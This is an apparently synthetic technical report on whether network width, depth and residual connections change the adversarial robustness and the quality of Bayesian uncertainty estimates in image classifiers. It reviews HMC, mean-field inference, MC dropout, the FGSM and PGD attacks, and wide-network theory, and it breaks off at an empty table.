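# Does network architecture change adversarial robustness and the quality of uncertainty estimates, and how would one test it?

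## Background: network architecture, Bayesian approximations and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its architecture consists of its layers, their sizes and how they connect, but not the numerical weights, which are set by training. This report examines whether architecture affects how reliable those probabilities are and how well the classifier withstands inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. The question arose when Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, observed that strong attacks fooled one image network while another seemed more robust. They left the effect of architecture to future research.

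Both of those networks were rough versions of a Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over many settings of the weights. The spread among these predictions is a measure of uncertainty, and an unusually wide spread might indicate that the input has been altered.

### Layers, width, depth and residual connections

A small network that sorts objects into two classes from four measurements might have three layers. The four numbers go into a layer of eight units, which feeds a second layer of eight units, which feeds a final layer of two units, one per class. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds another adjustable number, the bias. In the first two layers, called hidden layers, the sum then passes through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The final layer turns its two sums into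 probabilities. The layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every output of the layer before. The network's depth, the number of layers, is three, and the width of its hidden layers, the number of units in each, is eight.

The first layer has 4 × 8 weights and 8 biases, which makes 40 parameters. The second has 8 × 8 + 8 = 72 and the last 8 × 2 + 2 = 18, for a total of 130. Here is what happens to that total when the layout changes:

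| Network | Depth | Width of hidden layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 3 | 8 | 130 |
| Twice as wide | 3 | 16 | 386 |
| Two more hidden layers | 5 | 8 | 274 |
| Shallow, widened to match the deeper one | 3 | 13 | 275 |
| Starting network with a residual connection | 3 | 8 | 130 |

Doubling the width nearly triples the parameter count, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width. Comparing the first two networks therefore cannot separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. The networks with 274 and 275 parameters are almost the same size, but the deeper one is also narrower, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width. In a plain stack of equally wide layers, depth and width together determine the parameter count, so no comparison can vary one of the three alone.

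Residual connections are easier to isolate. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to the block and F is the function its layers compute, so the block has to learn only a change to x. If F is zero, the input passes through unchanged. In the small network, the shortcut could run around the second hidden layer, where eight numbers go in and eight come out. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that made the design popular, notes that such a shortcut adds no parameters and almost no computation, so plain and residual networks can be compared at the same size, depth and width, with almost the same amount of computation. Around the first layer, where four numbers go in and eight come out, the shortcut would need a matrix of 32 extra weights to make the sizes match. Even at equal size, a residual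 network may behave differently simply because it fits the data better, since the design was introduced to address the difficulty of training very deep plain networks.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A layer's width is its number of channels, which are the separate feature maps it produces. Here too, more channels or more layers mean more parameters. VGG13 and ResNet-50, the two types of network in Gal and Smith's remark, differ in depth, residual connections and fully connected layers all at once.

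### From one setting of the weights to many

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, and a network of this kind is also called deterministic. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well and would give different answers on new inputs. The Bayesian approach keeps them all in play. It starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data come in. Often this is just a bell curve around zero for each weight. The training data D then turn the prior into the posterior through Bayes' rule:

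p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The term p(D | w), the likelihood, is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training labels. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

The approximation on the right takes S samples w₁, …, wₛ from the posterior, runs the input through the network once for each, and averages the probabilities. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, minimizing the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights finds a peak of the posterior. An ordinary network is therefore a Bayesian network that keeps only a single peak of the posterior.

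The term p(D) is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. This integral has 130 dimensions for the small network above and millions for image classifiers. Practical methods differ in how they avoid computing it exactly.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over a surface that is lower where the weights are more probable. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for a while and proposes its final position as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects the proposal to correct for errors in the simulation. HMC assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, and its samples approach the exact posterior given enough computation, so researchers use it as the reference for other methods. The computation required is very large. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors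 Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a residual network of depth 20 with 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. When they compared separate runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed the usual convergence check, but some of the individual weights clearly failed it. Their samples are therefore a better reference for the exact posterior's predictions than for its location in weight space.

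Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit for HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. Other samplers now handle much larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, cite sampling on ResNet-18, a residual network with 11.2 million parameters, and report that sampling from a good starting point takes about as long as the initial training. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale under a realistic budget, so these samples are also approximations, though more flexible ones than the methods that follow.

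Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling from the posterior with fitting a simpler distribution, q(w), to it. Every weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean and a variance, and varies independently of all the others. Training maximises

E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

where the first term rewards fit to the data and the second, a measure of the difference between two distributions, penalises departure from the prior. Predictions then average over weights drawn from q. The method doubles the number of learnable parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note in their survey. For the small network that means 260 numbers in place of 130, and it leaves out the 8,385 correlations between pairs of weights. Smith and Gal give two reasons why variational methods tend to understate uncertainty. The fitted distribution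 may be too simple to match the posterior, and the fitting criterion punishes q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has little, so q tends to settle around one peak.

MC dropout is cheaper still. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step; MC dropout leaves the switching on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network repeatedly. Smith and Gal write the weights of a layer as

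W = M · diag(z)

where M is a fixed matrix that training has learned and z is a random list of zeros and ones. What varies from sample to sample is only z. The method therefore assumes that a set of thinned copies of one network can stand in for the posterior. With 16 hidden units the small network has 65,536 possible thinned copies, all cut from the same 130 parameters. This economy is the attraction: *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), which compares variational inference, deep ensembles and MC dropout as three of the most common methods, notes that MC dropout needs no more parameters than the ordinary network and no change in the training procedure. It is also the weakness. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) puts it plainly: the masks add diversity to the predictions but explore too little of the parameter space to represent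 the posterior. The dropout rate causes a further difficulty, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, since it controls both how strongly training is restrained and how much uncertainty comes out.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each trained network serves as one sample from the posterior, in the hope that different runs end at different peaks that deserve equal weight in the average. Sommer and Rügamer accept the ensemble as a strong baseline but call it a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Yet Izmailov and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were, even though variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior.

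### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more study does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it.

The usual way to separate them rests on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all labels are equally likely. For a Bayesian network,

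H[average prediction] = average of H[each prediction] + I(y; w)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, measures the aleatoric part, which is the average uncertainty of predictions from individual posterior samples. The remaining term, the mutual information I(y; w) between the prediction and the weights, measures the epistemic part, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label.

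Suppose two posterior samples of the weights give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for two classes. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy in natural logarithms is 0.693. Each sample alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the expected entropy is 0.325 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both samples instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the expected entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. The mutual information thus measures how much the samples' predictions differ, which a user can't tell from the averaged prediction alone. An ordinary network has a single setting of the weights, so its mutual information is always zero.

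Smith and Gal showed that uncertainty from missing knowledge can be separated from uncertainty due to ambiguity on real images. They blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending the pixels produced double exposures unlike anything in the training set, while blending the digits' compressed codes from a second network produced plausible but ambiguous digits. Total entropy rose along both kinds of blend, but mutual information, estimated with MC dropout, had a clear peak only for the double exposures, as a measure of missing knowledge should.

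Mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, can never exceed total entropy, so an attack that makes the network very confident in a wrong answer also pushes this measure down. Mutual information can also miss disagreement when each sampled prediction is uncertain. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different labels, but their mutual information is only 0.020. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one class of models and epistemic under another. Changing the architecture changes the model class, so it could move uncertainty from one part to the other without making the total more accurate.

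### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.10. If another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 of them are right, the gap there is zero, and the overall error is 0.05. A model can be well calibrated and still be useless. For example, if two classes are equally common, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every input has no calibration error but cannot tell the classes apart.

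Negative log-likelihood detects predictions that are uninformative in this way. It is −ln of the probability the model gave to the true label, averaged over the test cases, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true label scores 0.105, 0.5 scores 0.693 and 0.1 scores 2.303, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The measure also shows why averaging helps. In the example of the two disagreeing samples, using one at random gives 1.204 on average, while using their averaged prediction gives 0.693.

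Other metrics measure whether the uncertainty is useful for a decision, such as flagging out-of-distribution inputs. These are inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a photograph of a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The tester computes an uncertainty score for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and reports the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

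A model can also use its uncertainty estimates to decide when to refuse to answer. It withholds its least certain predictions, perhaps passing them to a person, and the tester measures accuracy on the rest. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 cases right. If it refuses the 10 least certain and these are exactly the 10 mistakes, accuracy on the remainder is 100%. If the uncertainty score carries no information, the refusals fall at random and accuracy stays near 90%. Measuring accuracy at many refusal rates gives a curve, and its average height summarizes the results. A more accurate architecture raises the whole curve even where its uncertainty estimates are no better.

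### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network errs. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common rule the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The attacker's problem is then to find the change δ that makes the loss L, the penalty for a wrong answer, as large as possible within the budget:

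maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f(x) is the network's prediction and y the true label. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, it is 0.3 of the full range. Feng and colleagues note that these budgets became common partly because they are large enough to make standard networks misclassify everything. Gal and Smith's definition of adversarial examples also covers meaningless images, far from any training data, that the network classifies with high confidence.

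The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the attacker's problem approximately in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient, ∇ₓ L, shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each component and moves every pixel by the full budget ε. If an input has two pixels, (0.5, 0.2), the gradient is (−3, 0.01) and ε is 0.1, then the attacked input is (0.4, 0.3). The second pixel moves as far as the first, although changing it affects the loss far less. In a picture with thousands of pixels, many such small effects add up.

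Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Standard versions take 10, 20 or 40 steps. When f is a Bayesian network, the attack should use the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction.

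Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. It is always an upper limit on the network's true robustness at that budget, because a better attack may find failures that a weaker one missed. Feng and colleagues tested an ordinary four-layer convolutional network that classified 99.3% of clean MNIST digits correctly, 37.2% under FGSM and 1.1% under PGD with 40 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated that network's robustness, and could also produce a misleading ranking of architectures.

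A defender can also try to detect attacked inputs and refuse them. Feng and colleagues test this on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs and average the accuracy over refusal rates from 0 to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5% and a random one 50%. A detector that refuses all the clean inputs first scores 12.5%. A network can do well on this test with a robust accuracy of zero, so in a comparison of architectures, "more robust" may mean either better at classifying attacked inputs correctly or better at detecting them.

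The defence with the best record against attacks of standard strength is adversarial training. At each step of training, an attack such as PGD produces altered versions of the training inputs, and the weights then change so as to reduce the loss on those:

minimise over w the average of max L(f(x + δ; w), y), with δ within the budget

According to Feng and colleagues, after nearly a decade of proposed defences, only the results from adversarial training had held up at those budgets. It would be more surprising if an architecture or Bayesian averaging made a network robust without adversarial training.

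### Three separate questions

Architecture could change the behaviour of the exact posterior, because a distribution over weights only determines how labels depend on inputs once an architecture turns the weights into predictions. Izmailov and colleagues obtained similar results from HMC under priors of several different shapes, and took this as a sign that architecture has more influence than the weight prior on which functions are probable under the model. This evidence is indirect, since they varied the prior in that experiment and not the architecture. A direct test would run HMC on several architectures and compare the predictions. However, to make HMC work well on their residual network, they swapped its normalisation layers for another kind and replaced ReLU with a smoother function, so the network with the near-exact posterior was not quite the one that people train in practice.

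Architecture may change the error of the approximation. If HMC detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.90 on both a plain and a residual network, while MC dropout reached 0.80 on the plain network and 0.88 on the residual one, the exact posteriors would be equally good at the task. The residual network's advantage of 0.08 under dropout would then come entirely from a smaller approximation error. Width and shortcuts could both have such effects. Widening the small network from 8 to 16 units raises the number of correlations that mean-field inference ignores from 8,385 to 74,305. Switching off a unit inside a residual block leaves the block's input intact on the shortcut, whereas a plain stack has no shortcut to preserve it.

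There is evidence that approximation error can be large. On handwritten digits, Gal and Smith found "holes" in the uncertainty from MC dropout, regions far from the training data where the model made confident predictions on nonsense inputs. They found none with HMC. But a high benchmark score does not prove that an approximation is accurate. Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC networks did surprisingly badly when the test images were shifted from the training distribution, so a cruder method can score better there because it departs from the exact posterior. Measuring approximation error therefore requires comparing a method's predictions with those of HMC on the same architecture.

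Architecture may change robustness in any network, Bayesian or not. If a residual network withstands PGD better than a plain one of equal size, and the margin is the same with dropout on or off at prediction time, then Bayesian averaging explains none of the difference. The cause would instead be the function the weights compute, or how well each architecture trains. Gal and Smith's observation does not distinguish this possibility from the other two, because it compares two approximately Bayesian networks. Distinguishing them requires a non-Bayesian counterpart for each architecture, trained on the same data and tested with an attack of the same strength.

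## Theory of ideal and very wide Bayesian networks

The exact posterior of a large network is impractical to compute, but mathematicians can describe it in two limiting cases. The first is an idealised network that fits its training data perfectly and makes uncertain predictions wherever it lacks data, and the second is a network with infinitely wide hidden layers. Theorems about wide networks also show how far mean-field inference can differ from the exact posterior as a network grows.

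### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith consider a two-class classifier whose output p, the probability of class 1, varies continuously with the input. They set a threshold t, such as 0.1, and call a prediction confident if p is above 1 − t or below t. An adversarial example is then either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a small change to an input that turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. An attack that only lowers the network's confidence does not count as successful.

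They prove that no adversarial examples exist if two conditions hold. The architecture must share every invariance of the data: if shifting a picture never changes its label, shifting it must not change the network's output either. And epistemic uncertainty must rise quickly enough away from the data. Each training example then stands for all its transformed versions, such as every shifted copy of a picture, and the idealised network gives each of these a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whichever is correct. The proof has four steps:

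1. Take a training example, or a transformed version of one, with label 1. The output there is exactly 1. Because the output is continuous, there is a ball around the example in which p stays above 0.9. For label 0 there is a ball in which p stays below 0.1.
2. Inside a ball, every input gets a confident prediction of the example's own label, so no change that stays inside can flip it.
3. Outside all the balls, the uncertainty condition requires the mutual information to exceed 0.325, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Total entropy, which is at least as large, then exceeds 0.325 too. That is possible only if p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prediction is not confident.
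4. Every input lies either inside a ball or outside all of them, so none is adversarial.

Gal and Smith illustrate the invariance condition with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, each forming one class. In earlier work by others, an ordinary network trained on 50 million random points from the spheres still had adversarial examples lying exactly on them. The output of a rotation-invariant network depends only on distance from the centre, so one training point from each sphere is enough to determine the label of every point on both. Without the invariance, a network could satisfy the uncertainty condition by giving uncertain predictions everywhere except at its training points. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would be useful only for points it had already been trained on.

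Architecture affects both conditions of the theorem. Convolutional layers help with invariance to shifts, but a fully connected network does not gain any new invariance just from extra width, extra depth or shortcuts. These features are more likely to matter for the uncertainty condition, since the layout and the activation function (the non-linear function applied in each unit) affect how fast uncertainty rises. Gal and Smith note that a wide single hidden layer with sine activations has the desired behaviour, while uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all in other models.

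They also stress that, although any network that meets the definition has no adversarial examples, they have not shown that any real network meets it. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, object that it is unclear how to check the conditions, since this would mean testing the architecture against every symmetry of the data. The uncertainty condition also assumes much of the conclusion, because it rules out confident predictions away from the data by definition. An attack may still push an input into the uncertain region, so the theorem supports detecting attacked inputs more than classifying them correctly.

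### From a wide layer to a Gaussian process

Wide networks allow a more concrete analysis, because the random contributions of many units add up to something simple. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and a single output, leaving out the biases:

f(x) = v₁φ(h₁(x)) + … + v_Nφ(h_N(x))

Here hⱼ(x) is the weighted sum that unit j computes, φ is the activation function and vⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output. Under the prior, all weights are independent with mean zero. If each output weight has variance s², the variances of the N terms add up:

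Var f(x) = N · s² · C(x), where C(x) is the average of φ(h(x))²

For ReLU units whose sums hⱼ(x) follow a standard normal distribution, C(x) is 0.5. With s² fixed at 1, the prior output variance is 10 for 20 units and 1,000 for 2,000 units, so the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32. In a classifier, a gap of 32 between two outputs gives a probability indistinguishable from 1, so the wide network assigns almost all probability to arbitrary labels before it has any data. Comparing widths with s² fixed therefore also compares two very different priors.

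The remedy is to set s² = σ²/N, with σ² fixed, so that the output variance is σ²C(x) at every width. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses this choice to keep the output variance finite. Some theorists instead divide the whole sum by N, which shrinks the variance as the network widens. For the ReLU example, the three choices give:

| Scaling | Prior variance, 20 units | Prior variance, 2,000 units |
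|---|---|---|
| Output weights of variance 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Output weights of variance 1/N | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output weights of variance 1, sum divided by N | 0.025 | 0.00025 |

With variance σ²/N, the output is a sum of many small, independent terms, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve as N grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. Their covariance is

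k(x, x′) = σ² · average of φ(h(x))φ(h(x′))

A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and k is its kernel, which describes how closely the outputs at two inputs vary together. Radford Neal showed this result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues extended it to deeper networks in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

These results concern the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior also converges, to the posterior of the same Gaussian process. For regression, where the labels y are numbers with noise of variance η², that posterior has a mean and a variance in closed form:

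m(x) = k(x, X) [k(X, X) + η²I]⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + η²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

X is the matrix of training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Neither formula contains the width N, so under exact inference the effect of adding units must eventually fade. Architecture still matters, but only through the kernel. v(x) also doesn't contain the labels, so the uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie and not on what the network learns about them.

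Real networks can come close to this limit. Matthews and colleagues compared finite Bayesian networks with Gaussian processes and found very close agreement in some cases. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) found that ordinary trained networks approached the accuracy of the matching Gaussian process on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as their layers widened. The Gaussian process's uncertainty also correlated strongly with the trained networks' errors.

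### What the limit leaves out

A fixed kernel means that an infinitely wide network cannot adapt its internal features to the task, as finite networks do. Recent theory tries to recover this. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study the rare weight settings that depart from the Gaussian process. The prior probability of such a departure shrinks exponentially with width, but the authors also multiply the influence of the data by the width, so the two effects stay in balance. The most probable prediction then comes from choosing outputs and kernel together, to minimise

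misfit to the labels + cost of the outputs under the kernel + cost of an unusual kernel

The best kernel differs from the fixed one unless all the labels are zero. In experiments with one hidden layer, the theory described networks of moderate width well, including departures from a Gaussian distribution. But the ordinary posterior does not give the data more weight in wider networks, and the result of Hron and colleagues still holds for it.

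Other changes to the model also keep the kernel flexible. If the prior makes the weights depend on one another, the posterior of a wide network can approach a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one, according to *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025). In the scaling used by *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the data still change the distribution of each unit's weights at infinite width. ("Mean-field" here refers to the scaling, not to mean-field variational inference.) Even under exact inference, whether width stops mattering therefore depends on the prior and on how heavily the data are weighted. None of these results shows that a moderately wide network's uncertainty estimates steadily improve or deteriorate as width increases toward the limit.

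### Why mean-field inference can lose the data

Mean-field variational inference can behave in the opposite way to the exact posterior. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large class of networks, the optimal mean-field approximation returns to the prior as width grows, so the network's predictions approach those it would make without any training data.

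A linear network, which has no activation function, shows why. Suppose the data imply a slope of β from input to output. In a network with one hidden layer of N units, this slope is the sum, over all hidden units, of each unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) calculates that when the slope is fixed at β, each weight keeps a mean of zero and almost its prior variance, but the two weights of each unit acquire a covariance of β/N. With 2,000 units and a slope of 1, each covariance is only 0.0005, and the covariances add up to the entire slope.

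Mean-field inference sets these covariances to zero, so it can express the slope only by moving the means of some weights away from zero, which its training objective penalises. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, compare this penalty with the improvement in fit for linear networks with one hidden layer. For one input with mean square 1, 40 observations, noise variance 1 and a least-squares slope of 1, their formulas give a penalty of at least √N · |w| for encoding a slope w with N hidden units. The fit to the data improves by at most 40 · |w|. With more than 1,600 hidden units, the penalty for any nonzero slope therefore exceeds the improvement in fit. The best mean-field solution then has an average slope of exactly zero, whereas the exact posterior of a very wide network has an average slope of 40/41, or about 0.98.

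Coker and colleagues extend the result to networks of any depth whose activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and cannot change arbitrarily fast. Tanh, a common S-shaped function, is odd. The sigmoid becomes odd after subtracting a constant, and a version of the theorem covers it too. For one hidden layer the argument runs as follows. Because mean-field weights are independent, the average output is the product of the average output weights and the average activations, divided by √N. With an odd function, positive and negative activations cancel unless the incoming weights have non-zero means. So weights in both layers must move away from the prior, which gives the bound

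|average output| ≤ (2/√N) · (1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL(q ‖ p)

where D is the number of inputs and KL(q ‖ p) is the penalty from the training objective. It cannot grow with the width, because the best solution must score at least as well as the prior itself, and the data offer only a limited gain in fit. If KL is 10 and ‖x‖/√D is 1, the bound is 8.9 for 20 units, 0.89 for 2,000 and 0.03 for two million. A similar argument covers the variance.

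Coker and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose to be useful at ordinary widths, but the effect can appear at much smaller widths than the bounds suggest. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) saw sigmoid networks revert to the prior at 1,000 and 2,000 units, with prior variances scaled by width. The full theorem applies to regression with Gaussian noise. For several other models, including a logistic one, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance of the outputs return to their prior values.

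Because of this collapse, mean-field inference can overstate uncertainty, although variational methods are commonly thought to understate it. In the example with 40 observations, the variance of the slope is 1 under the prior and 1/41 under the exact posterior of a very wide network. Mean-field inference approaches the prior value, so it overstates the variance by a factor of up to 41. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves that the variance can return to the prior even without hidden layers, using a linear regression example in which the number of parameters grows without limit.

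The theorem does not carry over to ReLU because ReLU is not an odd function. The average of ReLU over symmetric noise is positive and depends on the input, so small shifts in the output weights can add up to a useful prediction. Coker and colleagues shift the mean of each output weight by 1/√N. The contributions of the N units then sum to a function that does not shrink with width, and the penalty is N · ½ · (1/N) = ½ at any width. If the data follow that function, the mean-field solution does not converge to the prior as width grows.

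However, only certain functions incur such a small penalty. On a different dataset of two points, a ReLU network with about four million units stayed close to the prior. Across several real and synthetic datasets, ReLU networks fitted the data worse as they widened, but only some of them seemed to approach the prior. How mean-field inference generally behaves with ReLU remains an open question, which matters because ReLU is more common in practice.

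Practitioners often reduce the penalty for departing from the prior, which is equivalent to giving the data more weight. Zhang and Randrianarisoa studied how quickly the penalty must fall as the width N grows. They found that in wide linear networks the average prediction recovers when the penalty's weight shrinks like 1/√N, but the variance recovers only when it shrinks like 1/N, so no schedule of this type recovers both. In their simulation, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.026 and a variance of 0.25. At a width of 268 million units, the 1/√N schedule gave the right mean but kept the prior variance of 0.5, while the 1/N schedule gave the right variance but a mean of 2.051, the plain least-squares prediction. A tester who tunes the penalty separately for each width could therefore mistake the effect of the tuning for an effect of architecture.

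### Dropout in wide networks

MC dropout keeps the trained weights, so it has no comparable pull towards the prior. In a network with one hidden layer and scaled output weights, the variance of the output over random masks is

q(1 − q) · average of (vⱼφ(hⱼ))²

where q is the probability of keeping a unit and vⱼ now has variance 1 before the scaling. With random weights, ReLU units and q = 0.8, this comes to about 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 at any large width. In deeper layers the terms are no longer independent, because they share the masks of earlier layers. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks*, proved that in untrained networks these dependencies fade with width, and the outputs still approach a Gaussian process.

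This process, which differs from the one Hron and colleagues describe, captures the effect of random masks on a single set of weights. A bell-shaped spread is therefore not evidence that the spread has the right size. For trained networks, Sicking and colleagues only sketch an argument, based on the fact that the weights of very wide networks change relatively little during training.

Their own experiments suggest the opposite. They trained a network with seven hidden layers of 1,000 units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and ran images through it 30,000 times with dropout. In the last hidden layer, the inputs to about 40% of the units followed a bell curve, another 40% followed a skewed one, and 20% had much heavier tails. Shuffling the trained weights made the results resemble those of an untrained network, so the difference seems to come from correlations that training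 creates among the weights. When they built weak correlations into the weights of an untrained 50-layer network, the heavy tails persisted at widths from 100 to 2,000 units.

Theory therefore does not settle whether dropout uncertainty grows or shrinks with width after training. It could shrink if training spreads the same output over more units, because the effects of dropping individual units would then average out.

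### Do input gradients vanish?

Gradient-based attacks need a direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss. Suppose the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on data in which x₂ is always zero. The data determine w₁ but carry no information about w₂, which keeps its prior distribution, centred on zero. Raising x₂ then changes the output of almost every sampled model, but the increases and decreases cancel, so the average output stays the same.

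*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to neural networks, assuming unlimited data, a very flexible network and an uninformative prior. A perfectly trained network then has zero loss everywhere on the surface where the data lie, so the loss can rise only in directions that leave the surface. For every set of weights with a gradient in such a direction, another set fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. But the gradients cancel only if the two sets are also equally probable under the posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues, a group that includes the original authors, later described the earlier paper's cancellation claim as a conjecture and proved it for infinitely wide networks.

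The proof uses the Gaussian process. The average prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values k(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ. For a fully connected network, the kernel depends only on the products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ. If all the data lie in a subspace and v is a direction perpendicular to it, then v·x = 0 and v·xᵢ = 0. The slope of every kernel value along v is a combination of v·x and v·xᵢ, so the slope of the average prediction along v is also zero. This holds for any number of training examples. Unlimited data are needed only to remove the gradient along the subspace.

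The result rests on several assumptions, most of which fail to some degree in practice:

- The network is infinitely wide. Bortolussi and colleagues measured finite networks on data along a line in a plane. Under HMC with a noise level of 0.4, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.056 for 16 units, 0.061 for 64 and 0.013 for 512. In ordinary networks it fell from 0.43 to 0.12 between 16 and 512 units, so width reduced it without Bayesian averaging too.
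- Predictions average over the exact posterior. This is unrealistic for large image networks, and an approximation may produce small gradients for the wrong reason. In the linear example above, the wide mean-field solution has a slope of zero because it has ignored the data.
- The data lie in a flat subspace. Natural images do not, although the authors expect approximate cancellation if the data look nearly flat around each example.
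- The loss is zero wherever the data lie. With limited data it is not, and an attacker can still exploit gradients along the data surface.
- The network averages over the whole posterior. With 50 samples, the number used in the authors' image experiments, independent gradients that cancel on average still leave a random remainder of about 14% of their typical size. Even a tiny gradient can guide FGSM if its signs are informative.

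Even if every assumption holds, a zero gradient at the original input does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same further away. For example, with a common bell-shaped kernel, moving one length scale (the distance over which the kernel decays) off the subspace reduces the average output to 61% of its starting value. The theorem also does not cover attacks that start from a random nearby point or don't use gradients. The supporting image experiments did not hold up when Feng and colleagues re-examined them.

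The theorem is also of limited use for comparing architectures, because it gives a gradient of zero for every fully connected or convolutional network that meets its conditions. Architectures could differ in how quickly they approach the limit, but the theorem does not rank them by that speed.

### Predictions for width

The predicted effect of widening a network depends on the method of inference:

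| Method | Prediction as width grows |
|---|---|
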